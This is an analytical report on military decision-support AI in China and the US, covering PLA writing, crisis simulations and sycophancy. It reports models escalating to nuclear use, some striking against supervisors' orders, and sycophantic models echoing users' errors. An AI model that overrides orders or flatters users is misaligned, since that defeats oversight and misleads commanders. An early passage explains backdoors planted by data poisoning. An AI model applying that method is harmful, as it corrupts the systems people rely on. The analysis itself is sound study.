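An enemy can corrupt a model during training or deceive it in use. Deception can involve old methods such as decoys and camouflage, or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A pattern painted on a launcher might look like dirt to a person but cause the software to label the vehicle a bus. Authors in CSET's sample worried that false targets and camouflage could fool China's own sensors. In the newer articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed for the US research organization RAND, two authors also worried about fake signals, maps and videos made to deceive the PLA's AI.

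Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who can reach the training data might add a few hundred images of launchers with a particular marking on the roof, all labelled as trucks. The finished model would still recognize unmarked launchers and could pass its tests, which contain no such marking. When the war starts, the attacker paints the marking on real launchers so that the model will label them as trucks. Engineers call this hidden weakness a backdoor.

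Chinese authors have written about both the attack and how hard it is to prevent. Some of those covered in Bresnick's study pointed out that larger datasets are harder to protect, so adding data, the usual way to improve a weak model, gives an attacker more openings. Others cited a 2011 cyberattack on US drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as evidence that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have since developed a framework for rating how vulnerable different PLA systems are, according to Wang and colleagues. Other PLA researchers worry about physical attacks on the computing centers and power plants that AI depends on.

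A military can also be harmed by finding out that someone has tampered with its AI. In its 2023 study of AI and escalation, CSET describes leaders who discover a compromise, start to doubt whether critical systems will work, and escalate deliberately because a conflict already looks close. They may strike early, while they still can, even if the tampering did little damage. An enemy could perhaps cause the same doubt with a false rumour of a backdoor.

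### What changed in Chinese writing by 2025

Wang and colleagues reviewed articles from January 2024 to July 2025, by which time language models were in wide use. Data scarcity was still a common complaint, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, but some of the other worries were new. In March 2025, a PLA Daily article told readers to guard against "AI hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. Another article warned of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm keeps showing a commander what fits its patterns until he stops looking for anything else and might miss a report that contradicts the software.

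Chinese scholars also worried that AI would make mistakes no human would make. A staff officer knows what mistakes a tired analyst tends to make and can check for them, but he may not think to check for one he can't imagine. Two other authors argued that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without getting rid of it.

The PLA's apparent loss of concern about escalation from its own systems may not be real. Most of the writers Bresnick cited thought emerging technologies could harm strategic stability, for example by encouraging pre-emptive strikes. Wang and colleagues found relatively little on escalation, and what they quote is mostly about other countries. For instance, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that AI-enabled weapons would make a "hegemonic country" readier to intervene abroad.

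But the apparent change could be due entirely to the two reviews' different sources. Bresnick searched for articles on deterrence and strategic stability, so he was bound to find people who worried about them, and many of the authors he reviewed worked outside the PLA. Wang and colleagues read mostly technical journals and military news, and for some articles they could get only the abstract. They acknowledge that the PLA may discuss escalation in restricted journals or leave the subject to civilian experts.

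Their review also found no public evidence that the PLA has used AI to speed up its decisions, only articles about the idea. Most of these doubts are therefore about systems that Chinese writers expect, not tools they are publicly known to have seen fail.

### The limits CSET sets out for US commanders

In a 2025 report, CSET asks US commanders to consider a decision-support tool's scope, its data, and how well people and the machine will work together before they use it. Probasco and colleagues, in an earlier version of the same work, illustrate good scope with software that calculates what a sniper could see from a given position, a task narrow enough to test properly.

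Their opposite example is the all-purpose "battle buddy" that some vendors have demonstrated, a single language model that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to an unmanned vehicle. Nobody can test every use of such a tool, and because it answers in ordinary conversation, officers are likely to ask it for things that nobody has tested.

Even a perfect tool could not predict an enemy commander with certainty, because he can react to the prediction. If he learns that the software expects him to fire at dawn, he can wait until noon. Probasco and colleagues quote and reject a Russian statement that AI could eliminate uncertainty when assessing a situation. A 2020 Australian paper described high-level strategic decisions as beyond the AI of the time.

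The record of older military models supports their caution. According to research that Probasco and colleagues cite, few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. Headquarters use inadequately validated models anyway because they have nothing better.

CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their staff may use a tool, and that operators qualify on it before using it in lethal operations. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI safety, and keep records of failures. These steps would help a headquarters notice a bad tool sooner, but they can't supply missing combat data or make an enemy predictable.

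### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also tested whether language models give dangerously aggressive advice by having five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play out international crises. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

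In a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the same team cited a 2021 finding that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Language models may therefore not be the only cause of such escalation. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis scenario. According to Payne's (2026) summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and changed their decisions when the scenario was framed differently.

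The problem persists in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

How people set up a model can greatly affect how much it escalates, though. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each country's actions from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the model's average score across ten games was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation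 before acting cut it by 57%, to 2.76, and ended nuclear use.

This shows that a small change can make a model less aggressive, but not that the change improves its advice. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat would have scored very well. They also tested only one model. Since fewer than 50 extra words can make advice more cautious, other additions of that length might make it more aggressive, perhaps without the staff noticing.

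Payne tested much stronger models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash leading rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, with 30 options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side responsible that it was an accident.

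Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in every game with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

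*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a test closer to decision support, because the models recommend a course of action to a named country. Eight US and Chinese models answered 9,514 prompts, built from 151 scenarios, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time.

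The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked once would see a single answer with a tidy rationale and no sign that the next one might be the opposite. Asking several times would expose some of this inconsistency, but consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

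The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Because countries have different nuclear doctrines, Jensen and colleagues say some of this variation may be appropriate and don't call it bias. They also couldn't explain the differences between models by where the developers were based. Of the Chinese models, GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often of all the models tested, and ERNIE chose them least.

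### What the simulations can show

Both 2026 experiments tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results, partly because the researchers counted differently. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have a 28% chance of using them at least once in 16 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). That is still far below 64%, so something about playing a long contest against a rival probably makes the models more aggressive.

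Researchers disagree about what makes the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Much less has been published on how to accept defeat. Panda and Reddie also find it reasonable to suspect that training on human feedback encourages escalation, but this fits poorly with Rivera's results, in which the one model without such training escalated most.

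League and Dawson suspect that a wargame's rules affect whether AI players use nuclear weapons. In their own wargame, two AI-run nuclear powers in a border dispute found ways to avoid war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. Jensen and colleagues also used a menu and saw little nuclear use, which suggests that a menu alone is not enough to cause it. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario could separate the two explanations.

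Analysts also disagree about whether such games are worth running. Panda and Reddie argue that the games provide evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would fight. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly finds that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict a war, but a weaker one to using them to assess decision support, because a commander needs to know the model's own tendencies. League and Dawson's result suggests that those tendencies may depend on how the commander's staff word the task.

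Few studies have yet compared the models' choices with people's. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models and a group of business students the same briefings and options in four simulations, but business students are a poor substitute for a military staff. In the crisis games of Rivera, Payne, and League and Dawson, the models also carried out their own decisions without a commander's review, so the games can't show how often a commander would have refused a recommendation.

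## What each military tells its people about over-reliance

A language model's advice can change with the wording of the question, which often reveals what the officer already thinks. If he asks whether the vehicles on the coast road are missile launchers and adds that he is fairly sure they are, a model may agree more readily than the images justify, a tendency known as sycophancy. A researcher in The Hague described the danger this poses to armed forces in 2025, and the PLA's newspaper discussed it a year later.

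### The PLA Daily article of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to a military that increasingly relies on automated systems. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper accused AI models of supporting users' obvious mistakes even when the facts contradict them, and considered the danger far greater in military use than in daily life.

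PLA Daily blamed models' tendency to agree with users on developers' training methods and human feedback loops. If the people who rate a model's answers during training even slightly prefer agreement, the model learns to agree as well as to be accurate, because the ratings don't distinguish agreement from accuracy.

A second loop can start once the model is in use. An officer states a view, the model supports it, and he asks his next question with more confidence. PLA Daily warned that this could leave him in an "information cocoon", where his own prejudice filters what he sees. In the earlier Chinese warning about such cocoons, the algorithm's patterns did the filtering.

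The newspaper warned that in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, a model might distort an assessment or ignore alternatives to support a choice the user had already made, making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. In an intelligence cell, for example, the model might leave the drone video of fuel tankers out of its summary. In a wargame, it might play an enemy who does what the staff planned for. That could be the worst case, because the staff would then go to war with a plan that seemed to have passed a test.

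PLA Daily called for action against the problem, though a newspaper article can't order any.

### What a model's agreement is worth

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 60% chance that the vehicles are launchers. He consults a model that, when it ignores his opinion, is right 80% of the time whether or not they are launchers. If it agrees with him, the chance that he is right rises to 86%, because 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86. A sycophantic model sometimes agrees when it would otherwise have disagreed, so its agreement raises that chance by less.

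| How often the model gives way | How often it agrees with him | Chance he is right if it agrees | Chance he is right if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| Half the time | 78% | 69% | 27% |
| Always | 100% | 60% | (it never disagrees) |

Suppose the model defers to the commander half the time when it would otherwise disagree, and he doesn't know it. When the model agrees with him, he will believe he is 86% likely to be right, but the true figure is 69%. When it disagrees, he should take the disagreement as seriously as he would from a model that never defers, but he will see disagreements half as often. The example assumes that the model defers equally often whether he is right or wrong.

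Sycophancy also weakens the human check, because a sycophantic model's errors tend to be the ones the commander already believes.

There is good evidence that civilian models behave this way. *AI越“懂你”，青年越需要“我再想想”* (roughly, "The better AI 'understands' you, the more young people need to think again"), a China Youth Daily article by Kong and Xu (2026), describes a study published in Science the same year. The study found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic answers more.

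The finding on trust involved quarrels with friends, which are very different from air strikes, and officers may be harder to flatter. It should still worry any military that judges its tools by asking users whether they like them, because a sycophantic model could score well on such a survey.

Kong and Xu also distinguish praise that lacks evidence from a selective argument in which every statement is true. Checking the facts exposes unsupported praise but not a selective argument. For example, a briefing could correctly report that the vehicles are the right length, left a known missile base and are moving at night. A staff officer could verify all of this and still be misled because the briefing left out that fuel convoys do the same.

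### Kwik's two remedies

The earlier warning came from Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law. *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines the technical, organisational and operational sides of sycophancy in AI that militaries use for targeting and other planning tasks. Kwik's definition of sycophancy is close to PLA Daily's. The problem is practical for his own country because the Dutch army is developing a wartime assistant called DefGPT (Asser Institute, 2025).

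Kwik proposes better model design and user training. On the design side, developers could train a model on examples in which the correct answer contradicts the user. They could also test it by asking each question twice, with a different opinion stated each time. For example, one officer could say he thinks the vehicles in an image are launchers, and another that they are trucks. If the model's answer changes with the officer's opinion, the model is sycophantic. This test would suit militaries with little combat data, because it doesn't require knowing what the vehicles really were.

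Designers could overcorrect, however. A model trained to contradict people may also object to sound judgments, and its users would then learn to ignore it.

Training can start with how officers ask questions. If an officer leaves his opinion out of a question, the model's answer is less likely to echo it. Keeping opinions out is difficult in a headquarters, where the model's input may already contain the commander's plan, his earlier orders and the staff's previous questions.

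### Chinese warnings about dependence

PLA Daily published broader warnings long before language models were in common use. A May 2020 essay argued that human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear as AI spread from tactics to strategy (PLA Daily, 2020). It said armies might accept this because each major power adopts systems it knows to be risky rather than fall behind its rivals.

A year later, in May 2021, PLA Daily published an essay in favor of relying more on machines, on the grounds that decisions based only on a commander's experience are too slow for modern war (PLA Daily 2021). According to the essay, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find and strike a target almost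 at once. The essay compares very different wars, and the time needed to hit a target that a drone has already found is a poor guide to how long a commander needs to plan a campaign. But the figures show why a PLA officer might feel there is no time to check the machine.

Both arguments still appeared in 2026. In April, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported a PLA Daily commentary that called it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI, citing the war in Iran. The sycophancy warning followed about six weeks later. In November, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), on uncertainty in intelligentized command, argued that AI had embedded uncertainty in every link of the chain, where it was harder to see, rather than removing it from command.

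The fullest advice to commanders comes from *保持积极态度和理性认识，在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能* (roughly, "Embrace AI with a positive attitude and a clear head, and stay in control of it"), a late 2026 essay by PLA Daily contributors Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan. They worry that a constantly updated picture of the battlefield will persuade commanders that they have a god's-eye view. Software can also quickly produce a plan that looks nearly perfect. Sun and Li write that some commanders gradually come to depend on such plans, and may even hand over final decisions about life and death. They call this habit *wei suan shi cong*, or doing whatever the algorithm says.

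To counter over-reliance, they advise a commander to check the intelligence picture by comparing reports from different sources, and to treat himself as the last "gate" before a decision. If the system's instructions conflict with the design of the operation, he should step in at once and take back the authority to decide.

That last rule would catch an obvious malfunction but would probably miss sycophancy. A sycophantic model gives advice that closely fits the commander's design, so the conflict that is supposed to alert him never occurs. Comparing sources has a similar limit, since two reports confirm each other only if they come from different sensors and different models.

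Sun and Li also describe a less obvious effect of trusting the picture too much. Because the network lets a senior commander see and direct a single unit at the front, he may be tempted to run that unit's fight himself and lose sight of the wider battle. If he believes the screen shows him everything, he has little reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot. Few Western discussions of automation bias consider this effect.

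Loss of skill may be a bigger danger for the PLA than for armies that have fought recent wars. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that China uses AI wargames, predictive models and algorithmic planning as a substitute for combat experience, and that this reliance carries significant risks. When US officers doubt a machine's advice, they can compare it, if imperfectly, with what they saw in Iraq or Afghanistan, but a PLA officer who learned about war from simulations may be comparing it with the output of a similar machine.

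It is hard to say how common these warnings are. PLA Daily published at least four articles on the limits of AI in command between June and December 2026, so it covers the subject regularly. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) also treats the newspaper's assurances about human commanders as a theme going back many years. But four articles in a daily newspaper can't show whether warnings outnumber calls for faster adoption. The subject may also be receiving more attention because of events abroad. *PLA Watch #18* (Asia Society Center for China Analysis, April 2026) noted an increase in PLA commentary on how the United States was using AI in war.

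### What Chinese units teach

Accounts of training are harder to find than the newspaper's essays. Defense One (2025) reported that PLA leaders were drilling their teams to spot when their own machines were wrong. The drills are part of what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare", which mostly means deceiving an enemy's AI by disguising vehicles, feeding it bad data or overloading its computers. Troops who practise fooling a classifier should learn how their own can be fooled, so this may be some of the most useful training available to them. But it prepares them for deception by an enemy, and a sycophantic model can mislead its users without any enemy interference.

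One detailed account of AI training for troops concerns security leaks rather than over-reliance. In *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* (roughly, "Don't let an 'AI helper' become a security leak"), He Jialong and Chen Xin (2026) describe a unit of the People's Armed Police in Guangxi, southern China. A soldier whose fitness scores had stalled was about to ask an AI app for help by entering the unit's standards for a five-kilometre run with weapons and the rules for grading it. His platoon leader stopped him because an outsider could piece together such details to work out how hard the unit trains.

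The platoon leader told the soldier to ask the app general questions, such as how to breathe on a long run, but did not tell him to delete it. The unit now runs online lessons and issues cards listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before entering text. The soldier followed the app's advice and some of his scores improved.

The lesson covered what soldiers tell the machine, not whether they should believe its answers. Still, it shows that a Chinese unit can give ordinary soldiers simple guidance on AI, and a card warning against over-reliance would be just as easy to produce. Kong and Xu's advice to students is almost short enough for such a card. They suggest asking the AI for the evidence behind its answer and for the strongest case against one's own view, then deciding which choices one must make personally and take responsibility for.

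### US and allied advice

The US military has also faced pressure both to adopt AI and to be cautious with it. Its GenAI.mil platform gives personnel access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the "boundless opportunities to increase efficiency" that such tools offer, with examples ranging from drafting letters to analysing drone footage. Letters are much easier to check, because an officer can read a bad one and fix it but would have to watch ten hours of video to verify a summary of it.

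Senior Pentagon officials want people to use AI more. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the Pentagon has historically deployed too little AI and should integrate it rapidly across the workforce. If he is right, the department as a whole has suffered from something like under-reliance. But analysts who paste AI output into a briefing without checking it count toward a usage target just as much as those who check it.

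Warnings about over-reliance come mostly from journals and war colleges, and on the Chinese side from essays in PLA Daily. The Small Wars Journal article predicts in its subtitle that GenAI.mil will make the best users better and the worst users worse. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models can undermine human thought and communication, and considers this a greater danger than autonomous weapons. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) adds that stress and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable when time is shortest.

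In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) share the FPRI analysts' concern about the loss of skill. They draw on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that a great commander has *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a whole situation at a glance. In their view, officers develop and keep this intuition through practice and experience, so deferring to a machine erodes it. They also warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone uses the same models and nobody is left to notice what those models miss.

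The most practical US advice is to teach almost all soldiers something about AI and data. Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues make this case in *Trusting AI*, a 2023 monograph for the US Army War College, arguing that the Army can't leave AI to a few experts. Taiwan's army published a summary of the monograph in Chinese in 2024, so the advice has reached at least one force that expects to face the PLA.

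The amount soldiers learn about AI may matter as much as whether they learn about it at all. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew a little about AI relied on it most, so a short course could make cautious beginners overconfident. The experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so this risk is worth checking for but does not justify abandoning teaching.

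### How much evidence supports each remedy

The best evidence is for training, though it is indirect. The West Point cadets had better results, but Kahn and colleagues could not firmly attribute them to the cadets' AI teaching. A better test would randomly assign some officers to a course, then give all the officers the same wrong recommendations, whether or not they took it.

Simply warning people is easier, but it may make them too distrustful. The Australian trainees got no measurable benefit even from correct labels, possibly because they had been warned. A military that repeats the message of PLA Daily's articles too often might end up with officers who ignore good advice.

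Asking AI for rival recommendations has so far only been advised. Kong and Xu suggest that students have AI argue both for and against a position and then compare the reasons, and a headquarters could do the same with a plan. However, if one model writes both cases, it may give the commander's favourite the better arguments. Using two models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but as much as 20% if they err on the same questions. Commercial models are trained on much of the same text, so the true figure is probably in between, and a staff that assumes 4% will trust the models' agreement too much.

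Displaying uncertainty would answer the complaint that AI hides it inside the chain of command. The software could show the confidence of the whole chain instead of the last step, or ask a language model the same question several times and show how the answers split. Repeated questions would expose the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found in their benchmark, but not sycophancy, because a model that always agrees with the commander would agree every time and the screen would show complete confidence. The benchmark did not test whether officers make better decisions when they see such figures.

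Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument about intuition implies that staffs need practice without the system, and the Air France crash makes it plausible that people lose skills they stop using. Neither shows how much practice a staff needs. An exercise with the software switched off would also measure how often the staff is right unaided. Instructors could then switch the software back on, plant some wrong recommendations, and count how many the staff catches and how much good advice it rejects. A headquarters could use those figures to work out whether the tool improves its decisions.

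## Why Chinese military writing reserves the decision for the commander

Many writers in PLA Daily would want a commander to decide even if an exercise showed that a headquarters would do best to follow its software every time. Their main argument is that somebody has to answer for a decision in war, and software can't, however accurate it is.

### "Humans plan and AI executes"

PLA Daily set out this argument in full on New Year's Eve 2024. The article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a South China Morning Post report reprinted in The Star. It also described machines analysing data and suggesting actions while "final decisions rest with human commanders".

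In both descriptions a person makes the decision, but the software has a different role. In one, it suggests actions and so takes part in the planning, as decision-support AI does. In the other, it executes a plan after the commander has decided, perhaps by steering drones, and could be part of a weapon.

Several of the article's reasons concern AI's abilities. The writer considered AI limited by its algorithms, short on originality and opaque, whereas a human commander could adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. These reasons become weaker as AI improves. The claim about originality was already doubtful in 2016, when AlphaGo won with moves that surprised professional players.

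The argument from responsibility would still apply however much AI improved. The New Year's Eve article said that AI cannot reflect on its actions or take responsibility for its decisions. Lim cites a 2025 PLA Daily article that similarly argues AI can't settle who holds command authority, because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Decisions in war kill people and can lose the war, so others must be able to question, punish or remove whoever made them. Being questioned, punished or removed means nothing to a program, so a person should make the decision.

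That conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A commander already answers for what his subordinates decide, so he could also answer for a decision he delegated to a machine. Responsibility requires a person to choose to use the system and accept the consequences, but it doesn't obviously require him to approve every strike. PLA Daily's writers partly accept this. Lim finds that when they discuss autonomy, they would let commanders delegate a limited amount of it while keeping the power to intervene. So "the commander decides" in the newspaper doesn't necessarily mean that a commander would approve each action.

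The New Year's Eve article claimed that even autonomous missile defence typically relies on human operators for final decisions. Patriot's auto-fire mode is an exception. Yuan Yun and colleagues had also proposed in 2019 giving AI command authority for missile defence.

An older reason is the risk of escalation. The May 2020 essay in PLA Daily described a hypothetical, fully automated war in which AI picks out targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and quickly designs strikes on them. The opponent would have less time to respond and be more tempted to strike first. According to the essay, misjudgments by machines making strategic decisions could be devastating. This is an argument for keeping people in charge of strategy even if the machine is usually right, because one mistake could start a war.

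Other PLA writing gives machines a larger role, including the "command brain" theories that Iida traced and a May 2021 essay in PLA Daily that argued for relying more on machines. Kania cites a 2020 article by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology about War Skull II, an AI system for wargames. The headline celebrated the system's progress from "waiting on instructions" to "taking the initiative".

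### How often PLA Daily repeats the message

Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, measured how often PLA Daily articles affirm the commander's authority. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to pick out roughly 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. He then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, in words such as "the commander decides".

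| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| assert the commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

By 2025 the newspaper was printing the message about three times a week. Much of the increase reflects the growth in writing about AI. Authority statements appeared in about one in 21 AI articles in 2018 and one in 16 in 2025. At the 2018 rate, there would have been about 117 of them in 2025. Articles linking AI to command, the natural place for such a statement, roughly tripled over the same period, so the message became only a little more common among them. The figures show that enthusiasm for AI hasn't displaced the insistence on human command, but they are weaker evidence that the insistence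 has grown stronger, especially as they compare only two years.

A keyword search also doesn't distinguish a passing phrase from an essay's main point. An article could qualify, for example, by using "human-in-the-loop" in a description of US policy. Lim presents his numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper uses a certain framing, not as a close reading of every article. The counts reflect only what the PLA endorses in public, and officers may privately disagree.

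### The case that AI will stand in for weak officers

Procurement records suggest a less favorable view of the commander. In the Foreign Affairs article *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) argue that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that it would be overmatched in a fast-moving conflict. They argue that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support AI as an alternative to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps".

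Some of the requests behind this argument are for much more than a summary of sensor data. In their longer study of the requests, Probasco and colleagues describe one for software that would predict "the future direction" of certain kinds of events, and another for help with operational-level commanders' planning when major events occur. A third was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. These tasks require judgment about what will happen and what to do, and PLA leaders have complained that their officers' judgment falls short.

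A procurement notice describes what the software should do but doesn't explain why the leadership wants it. Every military with too much data and too little time would want similar tools, even if it trusted its officers completely. Evidence of the motive has to come from elsewhere, such as the "five incapables". Probasco and colleagues state as fact in their summary that the PLA views these systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officers, but in their conclusions they say only that it "may be particularly interested" in using them that way.

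The officers may also be improving. Kania describes a surge in realistic exercises since the term "five incapables" appeared, with specialized units playing the enemy. She also describes reforms to teaching at the National Defense University. According to PLA publications, the problem is still not fully resolved, but Kania warns against dismissing a decade of progress.

Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders' judgment with AI. He concludes that if this is happening, the leadership is imposing it on the PLA against its stated position, which he considers a reason to doubt that it will work.

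The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Lim's count concerns final authority and the argument in Foreign Affairs concerns reliance. A brigade commander who doesn't feel able to judge his software's plans can sign the one it recommends. He still holds final authority, as PLA Daily requires, but he relies on the software for judgments his superiors didn't trust him to make. Articles about final authority can't rule this out, however many there are.

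PLA Daily's ownership also casts doubt on the idea of a leadership overriding its army's position. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, so he could presumably stop the insistence on human commanders if he objected to it. He may agree with it, or he may not mind what the newspaper says about authority as long as the army gets the software.

### The purges

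On January 24, 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. According to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026), the official explanations included corruption and undermining the Chairman Responsibility System, which concentrates authority over the military in Xi. The real reasons remain uncertain, but some analysts think the two men had clashed with Xi over the pace of modernization.

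By August, two of the commission's seven seats were still filled, by Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders and nearly half had interim ones.

A leadership that distrusts its generals and has just removed the most experienced ones has more reason to look elsewhere for advice. Before the January announcement, Nouwens suggested that continued corruption at high rank could lead the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyal officers. But software meant to compensate for a commander's incompetence would need to give him better advice, while software meant to guard against his disloyalty would need to let the leadership see what he is doing and perhaps bypass him.

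Lim sees a contradiction between the purges and the newspaper's message, because the PLA is insisting that commanders are irreplaceable just as it runs out of experienced ones. The two are consistent if the message is taken literally, since a newly promoted general with no experience of war is still a human who can bear responsibility. But he may catch fewer of the machine's errors than his predecessor, so the purges could weaken the human check without changing any rule about final authority.

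The increase in authority statements that Lim measured had happened by 2025, so the purges of January 2026 can't explain it. Earlier dismissals may have contributed, but Lim compared only the start and end of the period, so his data don't show when the increase occurred.

Analysts also disagree about how much lasting damage the purges will do. Of those Lim discusses, Joel Wuthnow considers the disruption temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may have less standing to resist Xi's optimism about a war. Rob Pierce expects fear of visible failure to produce scripted exercises and inflated readiness reports. If Wuthnow is right about the officers and Pierce about the reports, the PLA could have capable commanders who receive bad information.

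### How a false report reaches the software

Suppose ten missile battalions each have 12 launchers, seven of which work. Each battalion's commander has watched his superiors disappear and doesn't want to admit to a problem, so he reports that ten work. A planning tool adds up the reports, counts 100 working launchers when there are 70, and recommends a strike that needs 90. If the commanders had made honest mistakes, some would have reported too many and some too few, and the errors would have partly cancelled out. But fear leads them all to report too many, so the total error grows as more battalions are included.

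Even software that works properly can produce a bad plan from a false report. And a truthful report on the day of battle would not correct a model that had already learned from exaggerated exercise results.

FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) made an early version of this argument, warning that military planning tools trained on censored intelligence could give China an inflated sense of its superiority before a war over Taiwan. Lim is more precise about which systems are at risk. An inflated readiness report can distort the output of tools that rely on what people write down, such as readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. It has much less effect on tools that recognize ships in satellite images or track submarines, because they rely mainly on sensors. The systems most exposed to false reporting are therefore the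 ones that could compensate for a command staff the leadership doesn't trust.

Software might also catch some of the lies. A program that compares equipment reports with fuel records should flag a battalion that claims ten working launchers but has used fuel for only seven. Officers who learn of this may start to falsify the fuel records too, but keeping several sets of records consistent is harder than inflating one number. Lim doesn't consider this use of AI, which would give the leadership a reason to want the software even though its officers lie.

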